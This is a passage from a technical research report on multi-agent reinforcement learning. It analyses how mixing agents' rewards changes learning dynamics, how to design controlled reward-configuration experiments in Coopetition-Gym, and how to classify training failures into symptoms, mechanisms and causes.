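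Suppose $\beta/\alpha$ is 2. With the original rewards, the agents keep randomizing and their total payoff averages 4.5. Doubling every reward lowers the limit to 1.4, and one agent ends up defecting about 91 percent of the time while the other cooperates about 91 percent of the time. The incentives are the same, but the failure has changed from randomizing to one agent exploiting the other.

Pangallo and colleagues find that a symmetric game always has at least one stable resting point under this rule. Cycles and chaos appear in games such as matching pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they don't. In chaos, strategies keep changing irregularly and small initial differences grow. Adding the randomness of individual rounds blurs these patterns but doesn't remove them.

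### Correlated payoffs

Real environments usually offer more than two actions. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) gave each of two players 50 possible moves and drew the payoffs at random. The key setting, written here as $G$, was the correlation between the two players' payoffs from the same pair of moves. At $G = -1$ the game is zero-sum, and at $G = 0$ the payoffs are unrelated. The players learned by the same attraction rule.

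Learning tended to converge when the game was close to zero-sum and memory was short. With long memory and uncorrelated payoffs, it tended to end in cycles or chaos. The most complex behaviour appeared at a payoff correlation of about −0.6, and Galla and Farmer said they didn't know why. According to Pangallo and colleagues, the version of Galla and Farmer's paper published in 2013 also covers positive correlations, where players with long memory converge to one of many possible fixed points.

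*Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) offers an explanation based on loops of best replies, in which players who keep choosing the best response to each other's last move end up back where they started. Such loops become common as players have more moves to choose from and as their payoffs become more opposed. The presence of these loops predicts non-convergence for six learning algorithms. Non-convergence also becomes more likely with more players. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) extends Galla and Farmer's model and finds that with many players complex dynamics are "not merely frequent but ubiquitous".

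Adding a partner's payoff to an agent's reward changes the correlation by an amount that can be calculated from the definition of integrated reward. The calculation below is original to this report, not a result from these papers.

Let the two payoffs $p_1$ and $p_2$ have the same variance $v$ and correlation $G$, and let both agents have weight $D$. The rewards are $R_1 = p_1 + Dp_2$ and $R_2 = p_2 + Dp_1$, so

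$$\text{Var}(R_1) = \text{Var}(R_2) = v\,(1 + D^2 + 2DG)$$

$$\text{Cov}(R_1, R_2) = v\,[\,G(1 + D^2) + 2D\,]$$

Dividing the second by the first gives the correlation between the rewards:

$$G' = \frac{G(1 + D^2) + 2D}{1 + D^2 + 2DG}$$

At $D = 0.5$, the effect is as follows:

| Correlation of payoffs | Correlation of rewards | Variance multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0.25 |
| −0.9 | −0.36 | 0.35 |
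| −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0 | +0.8 | 1.25 |
| +0.5 | +0.93 | 1.75 |

Reward mixing therefore changes both the alignment and the scale of the rewards. In the middle row, moderately opposed payoffs become moderately aligned rewards, and their spread (the square root of the variance) falls by 13 percent. For players who use the attraction rule, the smaller spread has the same effect as lowering $\beta$ by 13 percent. Galla and Farmer found that, at a given correlation, the boundary between stable and unstable learning in very large games depends only on $\alpha/\beta$. Changing $D$ therefore moves a game on their map by changing both the correlation and the effective $\alpha/\beta$.

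In the zero-sum row, one agent's payoff is always the negative of the other's, so the integrated reward is $(1-D)$ times the private one. For any $D$ below 1, this changes only the scale of the reward, and the agents stay completely opposed. A zero-sum game is therefore a useful control, because better-aligned interests can't explain a difference in results between the two rewards.

Unlike the spread, the average reward grows by a factor of $1 + D$ whatever the correlation. This doesn't affect the attraction rule, which depends only on differences between actions, but a neural critic still has to represent the larger numbers, which may contribute to numerical divergence.

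The correlation between the players' payoffs only roughly predicts how learning will behave in a particular game. The worked dilemma's payoffs have a correlation of −0.69, close to where Galla and Farmer saw the most complex behaviour, yet the attraction rule converges. At $D = 0.5$ the correlation of the rewards is +0.24, but the pure equilibria are still exploitative. The correlation crosses zero at about $D = 0.40$, and the equilibria do not change there. Pangallo and colleagues also generated random two-action games and found that games in which a dominant action settles the outcome were the most common at every correlation.

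### Settling down and going in circles

Neural networks adjust continuous parameters by gradient descent rather than picking from a payoff table. They take small steps in whatever direction reduces a loss, which here is the negative of the reward. When each agent does this with its own loss, their combined steps need not reduce any single function.

*The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) takes the matrix that describes how each agent's gradient responds to every parameter and splits it into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part. If only the symmetric part is present, the game is a potential game, and the agents in effect descend one shared surface and settle. If only the antisymmetric part is present, the game is Hamiltonian, a term from physics, and the agents circle the equilibrium. Most games contain both parts.

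One of their examples makes it possible to calculate what $D$ does. Let the agents choose vectors $x$ and $y$, with losses $x^\mathsf{T} P y$ and $x^\mathsf{T} Q y$. The symmetric part then depends on $P + Q$ and the antisymmetric part on $P - Q$. Mixing the losses replaces $P$ with $P + DQ$ and $Q$ with $Q + DP$, so

$$P' + Q' = (1 + D)(P + Q), \qquad P' - Q' = (1 - D)(P - Q)$$

Integrated reward strengthens the part of the game that lets agents settle and weakens the part that makes them circle. At $D = 0.5$, the ratio of the circling part to the settling part is a third of what it was under private reward. At $D = 1$, the circling part is zero.

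If a game has only the circling part, weakening that part slows the agents' outward spiral but doesn't stop it. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of losses $xy$ and $-xy$, with an equilibrium at zero. Each simultaneous step of size $\alpha$ multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $1 + \alpha^2$. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the squared distance grows by 1 percent per step, and with $D = 0.5$ it still grows by 0.25 percent.

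Gradient learners can also settle without cooperating. If each agent's parameter is its probability of cooperating, the symmetric dilemma has no antisymmetric part at any $D$, so the learners don't circle under any of the weights considered here. Below $D = 1/4$, they settle on mutual defection.

### LOLA and the tandem

The LOLA algorithm, which anticipates its partner's next learning step, was meant to escape such outcomes, and it largely does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Letcher and colleagues report that LOLA agents mostly learn tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, while ordinary gradient learners mostly defect.

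The same foresight can backfire. Letcher and colleagues describe two riders on a tandem who face opposite directions and pedal with forces $x$ and $y$. To move together they need $x$ to be close to $-y$, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards. Their losses are

$$L_1 = (x+y)^2 - 2x, \qquad L_2 = (x+y)^2 - 2y$$

Any pair with $x + y = 1$ is an equilibrium, and the average loss there is 0. A LOLA rider pushes harder in the expectation that the other will respond by giving way. The other does the same, and both overshoot. Letcher and colleagues show that LOLA's resting points satisfy

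$$x + y = \frac{1 - 2\alpha}{1 - 4\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. At $\alpha = 0.1$ this is 4/3, which implies an average loss of 4/9, and their 300 training runs also averaged 4/9. Their own algorithm, SOS (stable opponent shaping), reduces the attempt to influence the partner when it conflicts with reaching an equilibrium. It averaged 0 in the tandem game and matched LOLA in the repeated dilemma.

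They ran the tandem only with the original losses, but their update rule is easy to apply to mixed losses. The table gives the calculated resting values of $x + y$ under the three reward configurations. To make the rows comparable, it also gives the average of the riders' original losses in brackets, where lower is better.

| Reward configuration | Equilibrium | LOLA, $\alpha = 0.1$ | LOLA, $\alpha = 0.2$ |
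|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 1 (0) | 1.33 (0.44) | 3 (6) |
| Integrated, $D = 0.5$ | 0.67 (−0.22) | 0.92 (−0.08) | Grows without limit |
| Cooperative | 0.5 (−0.25) | 0.5 (−0.25) | 0.5 (−0.25) |

In the last column, the same algorithm with the same step size settles at a bad point under private reward, diverges under integrated reward, and finds the best solution under cooperative reward. Someone who tested only $\alpha = 0.1$ would have concluded that integrated reward makes LOLA safer.

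LOLA runs away under integrated reward because the losses are scaled up. It converges in this game only if $\alpha$ times the coefficient of $(x+y)^2$ is below 1/4. Integrated reward raises the coefficient from 1 to 1.5, so the product goes from 0.2 to 0.3. Dividing the integrated losses by 1.5 brings the product back to 0.2, and LOLA then settles at $x + y = 1.33$ with an average loss of 0.44. The average loss under private reward is 6, so the change in alignment does help once the scale is corrected.

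### What small games leave out

None of this transfers directly to the algorithms in Coopetition-Gym. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) notes that results from classical game theory "do not straightforwardly apply" when the players are interacting neural networks, partly because the loss surfaces are irregular. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that such games may have no Nash equilibrium, and that gradient methods can be expected to find local solutions at best.

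Repetition changes the equilibria too. The thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3 assume that the agents meet once or ignore earlier rounds. Letcher and colleagues note that both permanent defection and tit-for-tat are equilibria of the repeated dilemma under private reward. Agents may therefore sustain cooperation over Coopetition-Gym's long episodes at weights where the one-shot analysis rules it out. Contributions in Coopetition-Gym are also continuous, so raising $D$ may increase them gradually, without a sudden change from one game to another.

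Predicting a breakdown also requires knowing the order in which agents update, which can't be read from the payoffs. In *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2021), players take turns switching to their best reply. When the order of turns is fixed, play reaches a pure equilibrium in a vanishingly small fraction of large random games, but when the order is random, it does so in almost all that have one. The payoffs and the decision rule are the same in both cases. An algorithm that updates its agents in a fixed sequence could therefore fail where a version with a shuffled sequence succeeds, though the result may not carry over to gradient steps.

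Cooperative reward makes cooperation dominant in the dilemma, but the agents still have to discover this from their rewards, and equilibrium analysis doesn't account for that difficulty. As Du and colleagues explain, a single shared reward doesn't show which agent's action earned it. With six agents, one agent's poor choice may have little visible effect among the actions of the other five, so the agents may fail to learn an action that is clearly in their interest.

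The theory is also of little use for predicting how often each failure will happen. In Chicken with equal weights, either agent could become the exploiter, and the seed may determine which. The models don't include replay buffers or centralized critics, so they cannot be used to predict that MADDPG and ISAC will fail differently under the same reward.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) removes some of these simplifications by deriving equations for Q-learners in environments where the state changes and agents observe only part of it. The agents learn from batches of data, and the equations account for the chance that a given observation-action pair is missing from a batch. This is much closer to how real algorithms train than a repeated game with one state. However, the agents still keep a separate value for each pair, whereas a deep network would generalize across pairs.

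Other papers extend the theory to larger groups. *Convergence and Connectivity* (2025) studies independent Q-learners that interact over random networks. *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game* (2026) builds on Galla and Farmer and finds that agents linked by random interactions generally cannot learn the best available strategies. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* gives further evidence that scale matters. In one example, two equally large groups learn at different speeds, and multiplying both learning rates by the same constant takes the system from a fixed point to instability or chaos. Larger rewards would have the same effect in rules where the learning rate multiplies the reward.

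Small games therefore supply hypotheses to test on deep networks. Coopetition-Gym is convenient for such tests because, as Pant and Yu emphasize, its payoffs are explicit formulas, so a researcher can calculate best replies for any $D$ before training. The dilemma suggests the non-obvious hypothesis that exploitation should be most common at intermediate weights and rarer near 0 and 1. Testing this would require training at several values of $D$, because comparing private with integrated reward at a single weight can't reveal such a peak.

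## Running the same algorithm under several reward configurations

A researcher can test whether a changed reward changes the way an algorithm breaks by training the algorithm repeatedly in one environment and varying only the reward. Pant and Yu call this a reward-type ablation. But changing the reward usually changes other things too, and any of them might cause a breakdown that looks like an effect of partners' payoffs.

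### Choosing the configurations

Private, integrated and cooperative rewards are the obvious configurations to start with. Exploitation may peak at intermediate weights, so a researcher also needs to test several values of $D$, on both sides of any weight where theory predicts a change.

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) gives a way of finding such weights. Each agent keeps a proportion $s$ of its own payoff and divides the rest equally among the others, so its reward is

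$$R_i = s\,p_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} p_j$$

The self-interest level $s^*$ is the largest proportion of their own reward that agents can keep while cooperation is still the better choice for each of them. It lies between $1/n$, where all $n$ agents share their rewards equally, and 1.

This exchange creates the same incentives as integrated reward with equal weights if $s = 1/[1+(n-1)D]$. In the earlier dilemma, cooperation dominates when $D$ is above 2/3, so the self-interest level is 0.6.

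Some games have more than one threshold. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) includes an example in which agents choose how much to contribute. They contribute partially when $s$ is between $k_2/n$ and $k_1/n$, and fully only when $s$ is below $k_2/n$, where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants of the game. With four agents, $k_1 = 3$ and $k_2 = 2$, they contribute partially when $D$ is between $1/9$ and $1/3$, and fully when $D$ is above $1/3$. Training only at $D = 0$ and $D = 0.5$ would miss the range of partial contribution.

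In Coopetition-Gym, the extra term $M_i$ disappears under private reward. In the reciprocity environments, its strength also depends on $D$. At the default settings, an agent's sensitivity to its partner's recent behaviour equals $D_{ij}$, so doubling $D_{ij}$ at least doubles the reciprocity term. To vary only the partner payoffs in the reward, a researcher has to remove $M_i$ everywhere or keep it at the same strength in every configuration, including the private one.

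### Keeping everything else the same

The payoff rules are easy to hold fixed if the program computes payoffs first and builds the rewards from them afterwards, as Coopetition-Gym does.

Observations are easier to change by accident. By default, each Coopetition-Gym agent observes its own row of interdependence weights. Pant and Yu describe private reward as the case where all the weights are zero, but setting them to zero also changes the input to the agent's network. It is safer to leave the weights in the observation and stop using them in the reward, or to hide them in every configuration.

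Using the same seeds in every configuration gives agents the same starting networks and the same early random actions. Their payoffs should therefore be identical under every reward until the first update, after which the runs diverge. Comparing the payoffs before that update is an easy way to check that only the reward differs between configurations.

Training length can greatly affect results. In the Apache environment under private reward, MADDPG and MATD3 averaged about 210,000 after 600,000 steps and about 643,000 after a million. Pant and Yu's dataset contains runs of both lengths, so comparisons between reward configurations need to use runs of the same length. The runs also need to match in the number of steps an agent collects before its first update. This number differed between the short and long runs, and Pant and Yu use the difference to explain why divergence depended on the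 reward in only one set.

Steps are a better unit of training length than episodes, because some episodes end early. In the environment based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an episode stops if trust collapses completely, so agents that destroy trust go through more, shorter episodes in the same number of steps. Their return per episode can be low because they earn poor payoffs at each step or because their episodes have fewer steps, so it makes sense to record both payoff per step and episode length.

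The network should stay the same size, but its task changes with the reward. Under private reward, each agent's critic predicts a different quantity, while under cooperative reward all the critics predict the same one. The experiment can't hold the task fixed because it is part of the change being studied.

### Frozen or retuned settings

Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. Pant and Yu took these values from the papers that introduced each algorithm where possible, then kept them fixed across all environments and seeds.

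Frozen settings may suit one reward better than another. In soft actor-critic, for example, the exploration bonus is $\tau H$, where $H$ measures how spread out the actions are and $\tau$ is a fixed or adjustable multiplier. Tripling the reward changes the balance between reward and exploration in the same way as dividing $\tau$ by three. If integrated reward is larger than private reward, an agent with a fixed $\tau$ that works well under private reward may explore too little under integrated reward and get stuck, even if including partners' payoffs would not otherwise cause this failure. ISAC is less exposed to this problem because it adjusts $\tau$ automatically.

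An experiment can keep hyperparameters fixed across reward configurations if it is meant to show what happens when someone uses the defaults. To support a claim about the algorithm itself, researchers need to tune it separately for each configuration, with the same number of trials each time and with seeds that they don't reuse in the final comparison.

The right tuning objective is less clear. If a researcher picks the settings with the highest total payoff under private reward, they may select a learner that is bad at pursuing its own gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent too slow to discover defection would score highest. Tuning for the average private reward has the same problem, because private rewards add up to the total payoff. The researcher could instead tune a single learner against partners with fixed policies, since it can then do well only by learning to respond to them.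 Coopetition-Gym's constant policies would work for these partners.

Tuning also hides failures, because the search discards settings that fail. Researchers should report failures across all the settings they tried, not just the best one. They should also avoid retuning only the reward configuration that failed, because this gives it extra chances to succeed and tends to shrink any difference from the others.

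The main objection to retuning is its cost. Pant and Yu spent about $10,500 on computing, and trying ten settings for every combination could cost around $100,000. Varying one suspect setting where a failure has occurred is cheaper.

Pant and Yu did this for IPPO in an extended version of the Samsung-Sony environment, where agents also choose how much of the joint value to take for themselves. IPPO often settled on taking nothing, possibly because its exploration bonus was too small. They tried four values for the bonus, from half to twenty times the default, and most runs collapsed at every value. They conclude that the collapse is a structural feature of IPPO under this reward. That conclusion is too strong, because they varied only the bonus and tested only one combination of game parameters. Another setting, such as the learning rate, could still be responsible.

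### Scoring and saving the runs

After training, researchers have to score every run in base payoffs, because rewards from different configurations are not in the same units. They also have to decide whether agents should keep exploring during evaluation. Pant and Yu evaluate each policy over 100 episodes with exploration switched off.

Evaluating a randomized policy only by its most likely action can hide a failure. At the mixed equilibrium of the earlier dilemma with $D = 0.5$, each agent cooperates with probability 2/3. If the evaluation always used the more likely action, both agents would cooperate in every round and earn a total of 6 instead of 5.11, and the results would show no exploitation. Evaluating randomized policies with both sampled actions and most likely actions avoids the problem.

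The most useful record contains each agent's action, payoff, reward and value estimate at every step. For two agents and a million steps, this is eight million numbers, or 32 megabytes at four bytes each. All 6,720 runs in Coopetition-Gym's baseline design would take about 215 gigabytes at that rate, and more with larger groups. Value estimates are useful because a critic's predictions can start to rise above the agent's actual returns before any problem appears in the scores. Saved copies of the networks let researchers test a policy from before the breakdown. Coopetition-Gym saves a copy every 100,000 steps by default.

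Pant and Yu's behavioural audit can't replace such records. In its main part, all agents contribute at a given level, then one halves its contribution, and the audit checks whether that agent gains while the others lose. The program supplies these actions, so the results are the same for every algorithm, as Pant and Yu acknowledge. The audit shows what opportunities for exploitation an environment offers, but not whether trained agents take them.

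### A control for reward size

Integrated reward adds partners' payoffs and usually makes the reward larger. Pant and Yu acknowledge that their experiments don't separate the effect of partner payoffs from the effects of the reward's size and variance. They plan to investigate this in a later paper.

A scale-matched control separates size from partner payoffs. The researcher trains the algorithm on private reward multiplied by the factor by which integrated reward would have been larger:

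$$R_i^{\text{control}} = [\,1 + (n-1)D\,]\,p_i$$

For five agents at $D = 0.5$, the control multiplies every payoff by 3. Multiplying every payoff by a positive number doesn't change the incentives, and *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* notes that it doesn't change the self-interest level either. Agents in the control therefore still have no reason to care about their partners' payoffs, but their critics have to represent values about as large as under integrated reward.

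The opposite control divides integrated reward by the same factor. This keeps the partner payoffs but removes the increase in size, and it gives exactly the reward-exchange formula with $s = 1/3$. Together with the two original configurations, the controls form a two-by-two design:

| | Size of private reward | Size of integrated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | $p_i$ | $3p_i$ |
| Partner payoffs included | $\frac{1}{3}(p_i + 0.5\sum_{j \neq i} p_j)$ | $p_i + 0.5\sum_{j \neq i} p_j$ |

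If both large rewards cause a breakdown and neither small one does, size is the likely cause. If the algorithm breaks whenever the reward includes partner payoffs, whatever its size, the partner payoffs are the cause. If it breaks only under ordinary integrated reward, the breakdown requires both large size and partner payoffs. For cooperative reward, the corresponding test is to train on the sum of all payoffs instead of the average, which makes the reward $n$ times as large without changing the incentives.

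The formula matches the average reward only when the agents have equal payoffs and equal weights. In the Samsung-Sony example with payoffs of 10 and 4, the integrated reward is 1.26 times Samsung's private reward and 3.15 times Sony's. A separate factor for each agent corrects this mismatch. The researcher can calculate each factor by running a fixed policy and dividing the agent's average integrated reward by its average payoff.

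The spread of the rewards may still not match. If five agents' payoffs vary independently and equally, integrated reward at $D = 0.5$ has only 1.41 times the spread of private reward, while the control has three times the spread. An algorithm could then fail under the control even though it wouldn't fail under integrated reward. To match both the average and the spread, the researcher could multiply the private reward by 1.41 and add a constant. With an average payoff of 10, the constant would be 15.9, which brings the average to 30. Adding a constant is safe only if the length of an episode doesn't depend on the agents' behaviour, because otherwise they gain a new incentive to keep the episode going.

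Some training programs also divide rewards by their recent spread. This cancels the multiplication, so the control would behave like ordinary private reward. Checking for this before training helps avoid a result that could look like evidence that reward size doesn't matter.

### Pong from competition to cooperation

In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues trained two independent Q-learners with neural networks to play the video game Pong, in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball. A player who missed the ball always received −1. The reward for the player who scored, $\rho$, took nine values from +1, as in ordinary Pong, to −1, which penalised both players equally.

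Changing $\rho$ introduces a penalty that both players receive when either loses the ball. Each player's reward is the ordinary one multiplied by $(1+\rho)/2$, minus $(1-\rho)/2$. Mixing the players' ordinary payoffs could not have produced this range of rewards, because Pong is zero-sum.

Each pair trained for 12.5 million steps. In ten test games per pair, the averages were:

| Reward for scoring, $\rho$ | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per paddle hit | Frames before serving |
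|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 7.6 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.2 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 410 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 655 | 0.01 | 393 |

As the rewards moved from competitive to cooperative, rallies first became shorter and then longer. Comparing only the two extremes would have missed the initial decline and suggested that cooperative rewards simply lengthen rallies.

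When $\rho$ was zero or below, the agents also stopped serving. The player who has just scored must relaunch the ball, but under these settings no rally can end in a positive reward, so the player does better by waiting. Play resumed only because the agents acted at random 1 percent of the time during testing. One of the four possible actions relaunches the ball, so this happened by chance about once every 400 frames, which explains the serving times of around 400 frames.

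Refusing to serve is a breakdown if the minimum requirement is that the agents play the game, even though it is a success by their own reward. Tampuu and colleagues found it because they recorded serving times; the length of the rallies does not reveal it.

Evenly matched players should expect to lose reward by serving, even at many positive values of $\rho$. To break even, the server must win a fraction $1/(1+\rho)$ of the rallies, which is 67 percent at $\rho = 0.5$ and 80 percent at $\rho = 0.25$. The agents at these values still chose to serve in at least some situations, perhaps because they overestimated their expected reward. In ordinary Pong, two equally good players should expect a reward of about zero, but both networks predicted about 0.5 in most situations. Tampuu and colleagues suggest that more accurate estimates might produce cooperation at higher values of $\rho$.

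They report no repeated training runs, so it is impossible to tell how often another pair of agents would have behaved the same way. The averages at the cooperative end are also unstable. At $\rho = -1$, the standard deviation of paddle hits across games was 543, because the agents only sometimes found a way to keep the ball in play indefinitely.

### Partial and full sharing

Later work moved to games in which the agents' interests conflict only partly. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) studied agents with a built-in aversion to unequal rewards. McKee and colleagues (2020) warned that a high average reward can hide inequality, a warning that Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) cite in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*.

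Radke and colleagues divided agents into teams and rewarded each agent with a weighted mix of its own payoff, its team's average and the whole population's average. They call these weights the agent's credo. The weights add up to 1 and vary in steps of 0.2, which gives 21 combinations. This design avoids the units problem, because the rewards add up to the total payoff when all agents have the same weights and all teams are the same size.

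The 21 combinations were tested in Cleanup, where agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat, but apples grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, which earns nothing. Six agents in three teams of two learned by PPO, with eight seeds for each combination. The agents could see which team the others belonged to even when the reward didn't depend on teams, so the observations stayed the same.

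| Weights (self, team, everyone) | Mean reward per episode | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 230.3 | Four agents clean and two pick apples |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 305.5 | Two clean and four pick |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 299.4 | Two clean and four pick |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 249.8 | Too little cleaning, with one agent partly free-riding |

Agents rewarded only for their own apples did worst. Full sharing was better, but adding a small amount of self-interest raised the average by another 33 percent. Radke and colleagues explain that under full sharing, the cleaners received so much from the two pickers that they were under no pressure to start picking. The researchers also suspect that sharing among many agents makes it harder for each one to learn what its own actions contributed.

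The scores in the first and last rows of the table are within 9 percent of each other, but the two groups fail in opposite ways. One cleans too much and improves with more self-interest, while the other cleans too little and improves with less. This is evidence that changing the reward can change how the algorithm fails.

This evidence is only suggestive, however, because each description of behaviour comes from one run that Radke and colleagues chose as typical, and they don't say how many of the eight runs behaved that way. The apple counts suggest that the runs varied. In the example run with weights of 0.2, 0 and 0.8, four agents picked about 600 apples each, which would average 400 across all six agents, well above the reported 305.5. Either this run was unusually good or something else, such as penalties from the agents' punishment beam, reduced the rewards.

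The winning mix is equivalent to an interdependence weight of $D = 0.4$, with the reward divided by 3. With six agents and weights of 0.2 on oneself and 0.8 on everyone, an agent's own payoff counts for 0.2 + 0.8/6 = 0.333 and each partner's for 0.133. Without team weights, the next combination tested is full sharing, where $D = 1$, so the best weight could be anywhere in a wide untested range around 0.4.

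Cleanup also shows why fairness should be calculated from base payoffs. Radke and colleagues measure equality from the shared rewards, so full sharing scores 1 by definition. If $k$ of $n$ agents pick equal numbers of apples and the rest pick none, the same measure applied to the apples gives $k/n$. Full sharing then scores 0.33, while the mix with 0.2 self-interest scores 0.67. The ranking reverses because equality in shared rewards reflects the experimenters' sharing rule rather than how the agents divided the apples.

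In a second experiment, 25 agents in five teams played the prisoner's dilemma with randomly chosen partners. Radke and colleagues calculated that agents rewarded only for their team's average had an incentive to defect in eight of nine versions of the game. But the trained agents learned to cooperate in five of the nine, so they cooperated against their incentives in at least four. A researcher who assigned failure modes from the equilibria alone would have mislabelled these runs.

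### More recent comparisons

*Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (2023) describes agents that adjust their own credo during training. They play Cleanup for 320 million steps and update its weights every 96,000 steps, so the reward can change more than 3,000 times in one run. A breakdown therefore can't be attributed to a single reward configuration, and tracing it would require a log of the weights used at each step.

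*SocialJax* (2025), a more recent suite of social dilemmas, tests IPPO under individual and common reward, alongside several other methods, including MAPPO. Comparing the two versions of IPPO best isolates the effect of the reward, because switching to MAPPO also changes the critic. Some of the individual-reward agents share one network and others have their own, so the versions compared must also match in this respect. The suite measures cooperative and competitive behaviour as well as returns.

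The studies with reported behaviour differ in how much they can contribute to a classification of failures:

| Study | Reward configurations | Seeds per configuration | Recorded besides the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampuu and colleagues, Pong | 9 | No repeats reported | Rally length, wall bounces, serving time, value estimates |
| Radke and colleagues, prisoner's dilemma | 21 | 5 | Cooperation with teammates and with others |
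| Radke and colleagues, Cleanup | 21 | 8 | Apples picked and cleaning by each agent, equality |
| Pant and Yu, Coopetition-Gym | 3 | 7 in the baseline | Training returns and whether they stayed finite |

Pant and Yu have by far the most runs, but their reported results show much less clearly what the agents did than those from Pong and Cleanup. The Pong and Cleanup results, however, don't include counts of how many training runs failed in each way. Anyone repeating the Cleanup experiment could easily get these counts by recording the number of cleaners at the end of every run.

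## Sorting breakdowns into failure modes

Researchers can reliably count how many runs fail in each way only if two people would put the same run in the same category. Many existing lists of failure modes don't allow this because they mix descriptions of what the agents did with explanations of why they did it.

### Symptom, mechanism and cause

The climbing game, a small test problem in a survey by Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, shows why the difference matters. Two agents each choose a, b or c, and both receive the same payoff:

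| | Agent 2 chooses a | Agent 2 chooses b | Agent 2 chooses c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 chooses b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1 chooses c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11, but two ordinary Q-learners can easily end up with 7. An independent learner can't observe its partner's action, so it values each of its actions at the average payoff over whatever the partner does. While agent 2 is still choosing at random, agent 1's averages are −6.33 for a, −5.67 for b and 1.67 for c. Action c also has the highest average for agent 2. Once both mostly choose c, agent 1 can raise the payoff from 5 to 6 by switching to b, and agent 2 can then raise it to 7 by doing the same. They get stuck there because an agent that moves to a alone lowers the payoff to −30.

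An optimistic learner avoids this failure because it values each action at the highest payoff that action has produced, which is 11 for a and 7 for b. But in another version of the game, the payoff when both learners choose b is 14 or 0 with equal probability, which still averages 7. Two optimistic learners now value b at 14, so they settle on it.

| | Ordinary learners, fixed payoffs | Optimistic learners, random payoffs |
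|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Both choose b and average 7 | Both choose b and average 7 |
| Mechanism | Averaging over the partner's choices makes a look bad | Remembering only the best payoff makes b look good |
| Cause | The −30 penalty, combined with exploration | The random payoff |
| Repair | More optimism | Less optimism |

Engineers separate these levels in failure mode and effects analysis, a standard way of reviewing a machine's design. If a pump stops delivering water, the symptom is the missing flow, the mechanism might be a seized bearing, and the cause might be a lack of oil.

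Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, do something similar for simulated economies and markets whose agents are language models. They first mark an extreme event wherever a risk measure crosses a threshold set by experts. They then estimate how much each agent's actions contributed by rerunning the simulation with some of the actions replaced by safe ones. These estimates showed, as the threshold alone could not, that risk often built up long before the event in the economic simulation but mostly appeared just before it in the financial market.

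Researchers should name failure modes after symptoms, which they can observe in the record of a run. Identifying a mechanism takes further tests, and identifying a cause takes an experiment that changes the suspected cause. Naming a mode after its cause would also make the comparison between reward configurations circular. If "failure due to shared reward" were a category, it could occur only under shared reward, however the agents behaved.

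### What existing lists classify

Matignon and colleagues identify five reasons why independent learners with a common reward fail to coordinate:

- Pareto-selection: the game has several best outcomes, and mixing choices from two of them gives a worse one.
- Non-stationarity: partners change their policies while the agent is learning.
- Stochasticity: payoffs or state changes are random, so an agent can't tell bad luck from a change in its partner's behaviour.
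- Alter-exploration: partners' exploratory actions distort what the agent learns.
- Shadowed equilibria: leaving a good equilibrium alone is so costly that a safer action looks better on average.

Pareto-selection, stochasticity and shadowed equilibria are features of the game, so they are possible causes. Non-stationarity and alter-exploration are mechanisms, so none of the five is a symptom. Alter-exploration gets worse as the number of agents grows. If each of $n$ agents explores with probability $\varepsilon$, at least one explores with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this is about 10 percent for two agents and 26 percent for six.

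These factors also combine in the climbing game. Suppose both agents have accurate value estimates, explore at a fixed rate, and try their two other actions equally often when they explore. By the payoff table, if each explores on more than 8 percent of steps, they stay at c and get 5. Between 5.4 and 8 percent, agent 1 moves to b and they get 6. Below 5.4 percent, both move to b and get 7. The shadowed equilibrium and the exploration rate jointly determine the result, so assigning the failure to just one of the five factors would be arbitrary.

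The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a related term, relative overgeneralization, for cases where agents converge on an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another one, because the better equilibrium is shadowed. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example with equilibria worth 10, 6 and 4. A central controller that picks both agents' actions gets 10 immediately, while two independent Q-learners converge to 4.

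This definition combines a symptom (a poor equilibrium) with a cause (a shadowed one). Applied strictly, it covers climbing-game agents stuck at b but not those stuck at c, because agent 1 could gain by switching away from c, which means c isn't an equilibrium. Two runs that differ only in how much the agents explore would therefore get different labels. The term "shadowed equilibrium" has also changed meaning. According to Matignon and colleagues, Fulda and Ventura introduced it in 2007 for what the later survey calls the Pareto-selection problem.

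All these terms assume that agents share one reward, so they fit Coopetition-Gym's cooperative configuration but do not cover one agent exploiting another.

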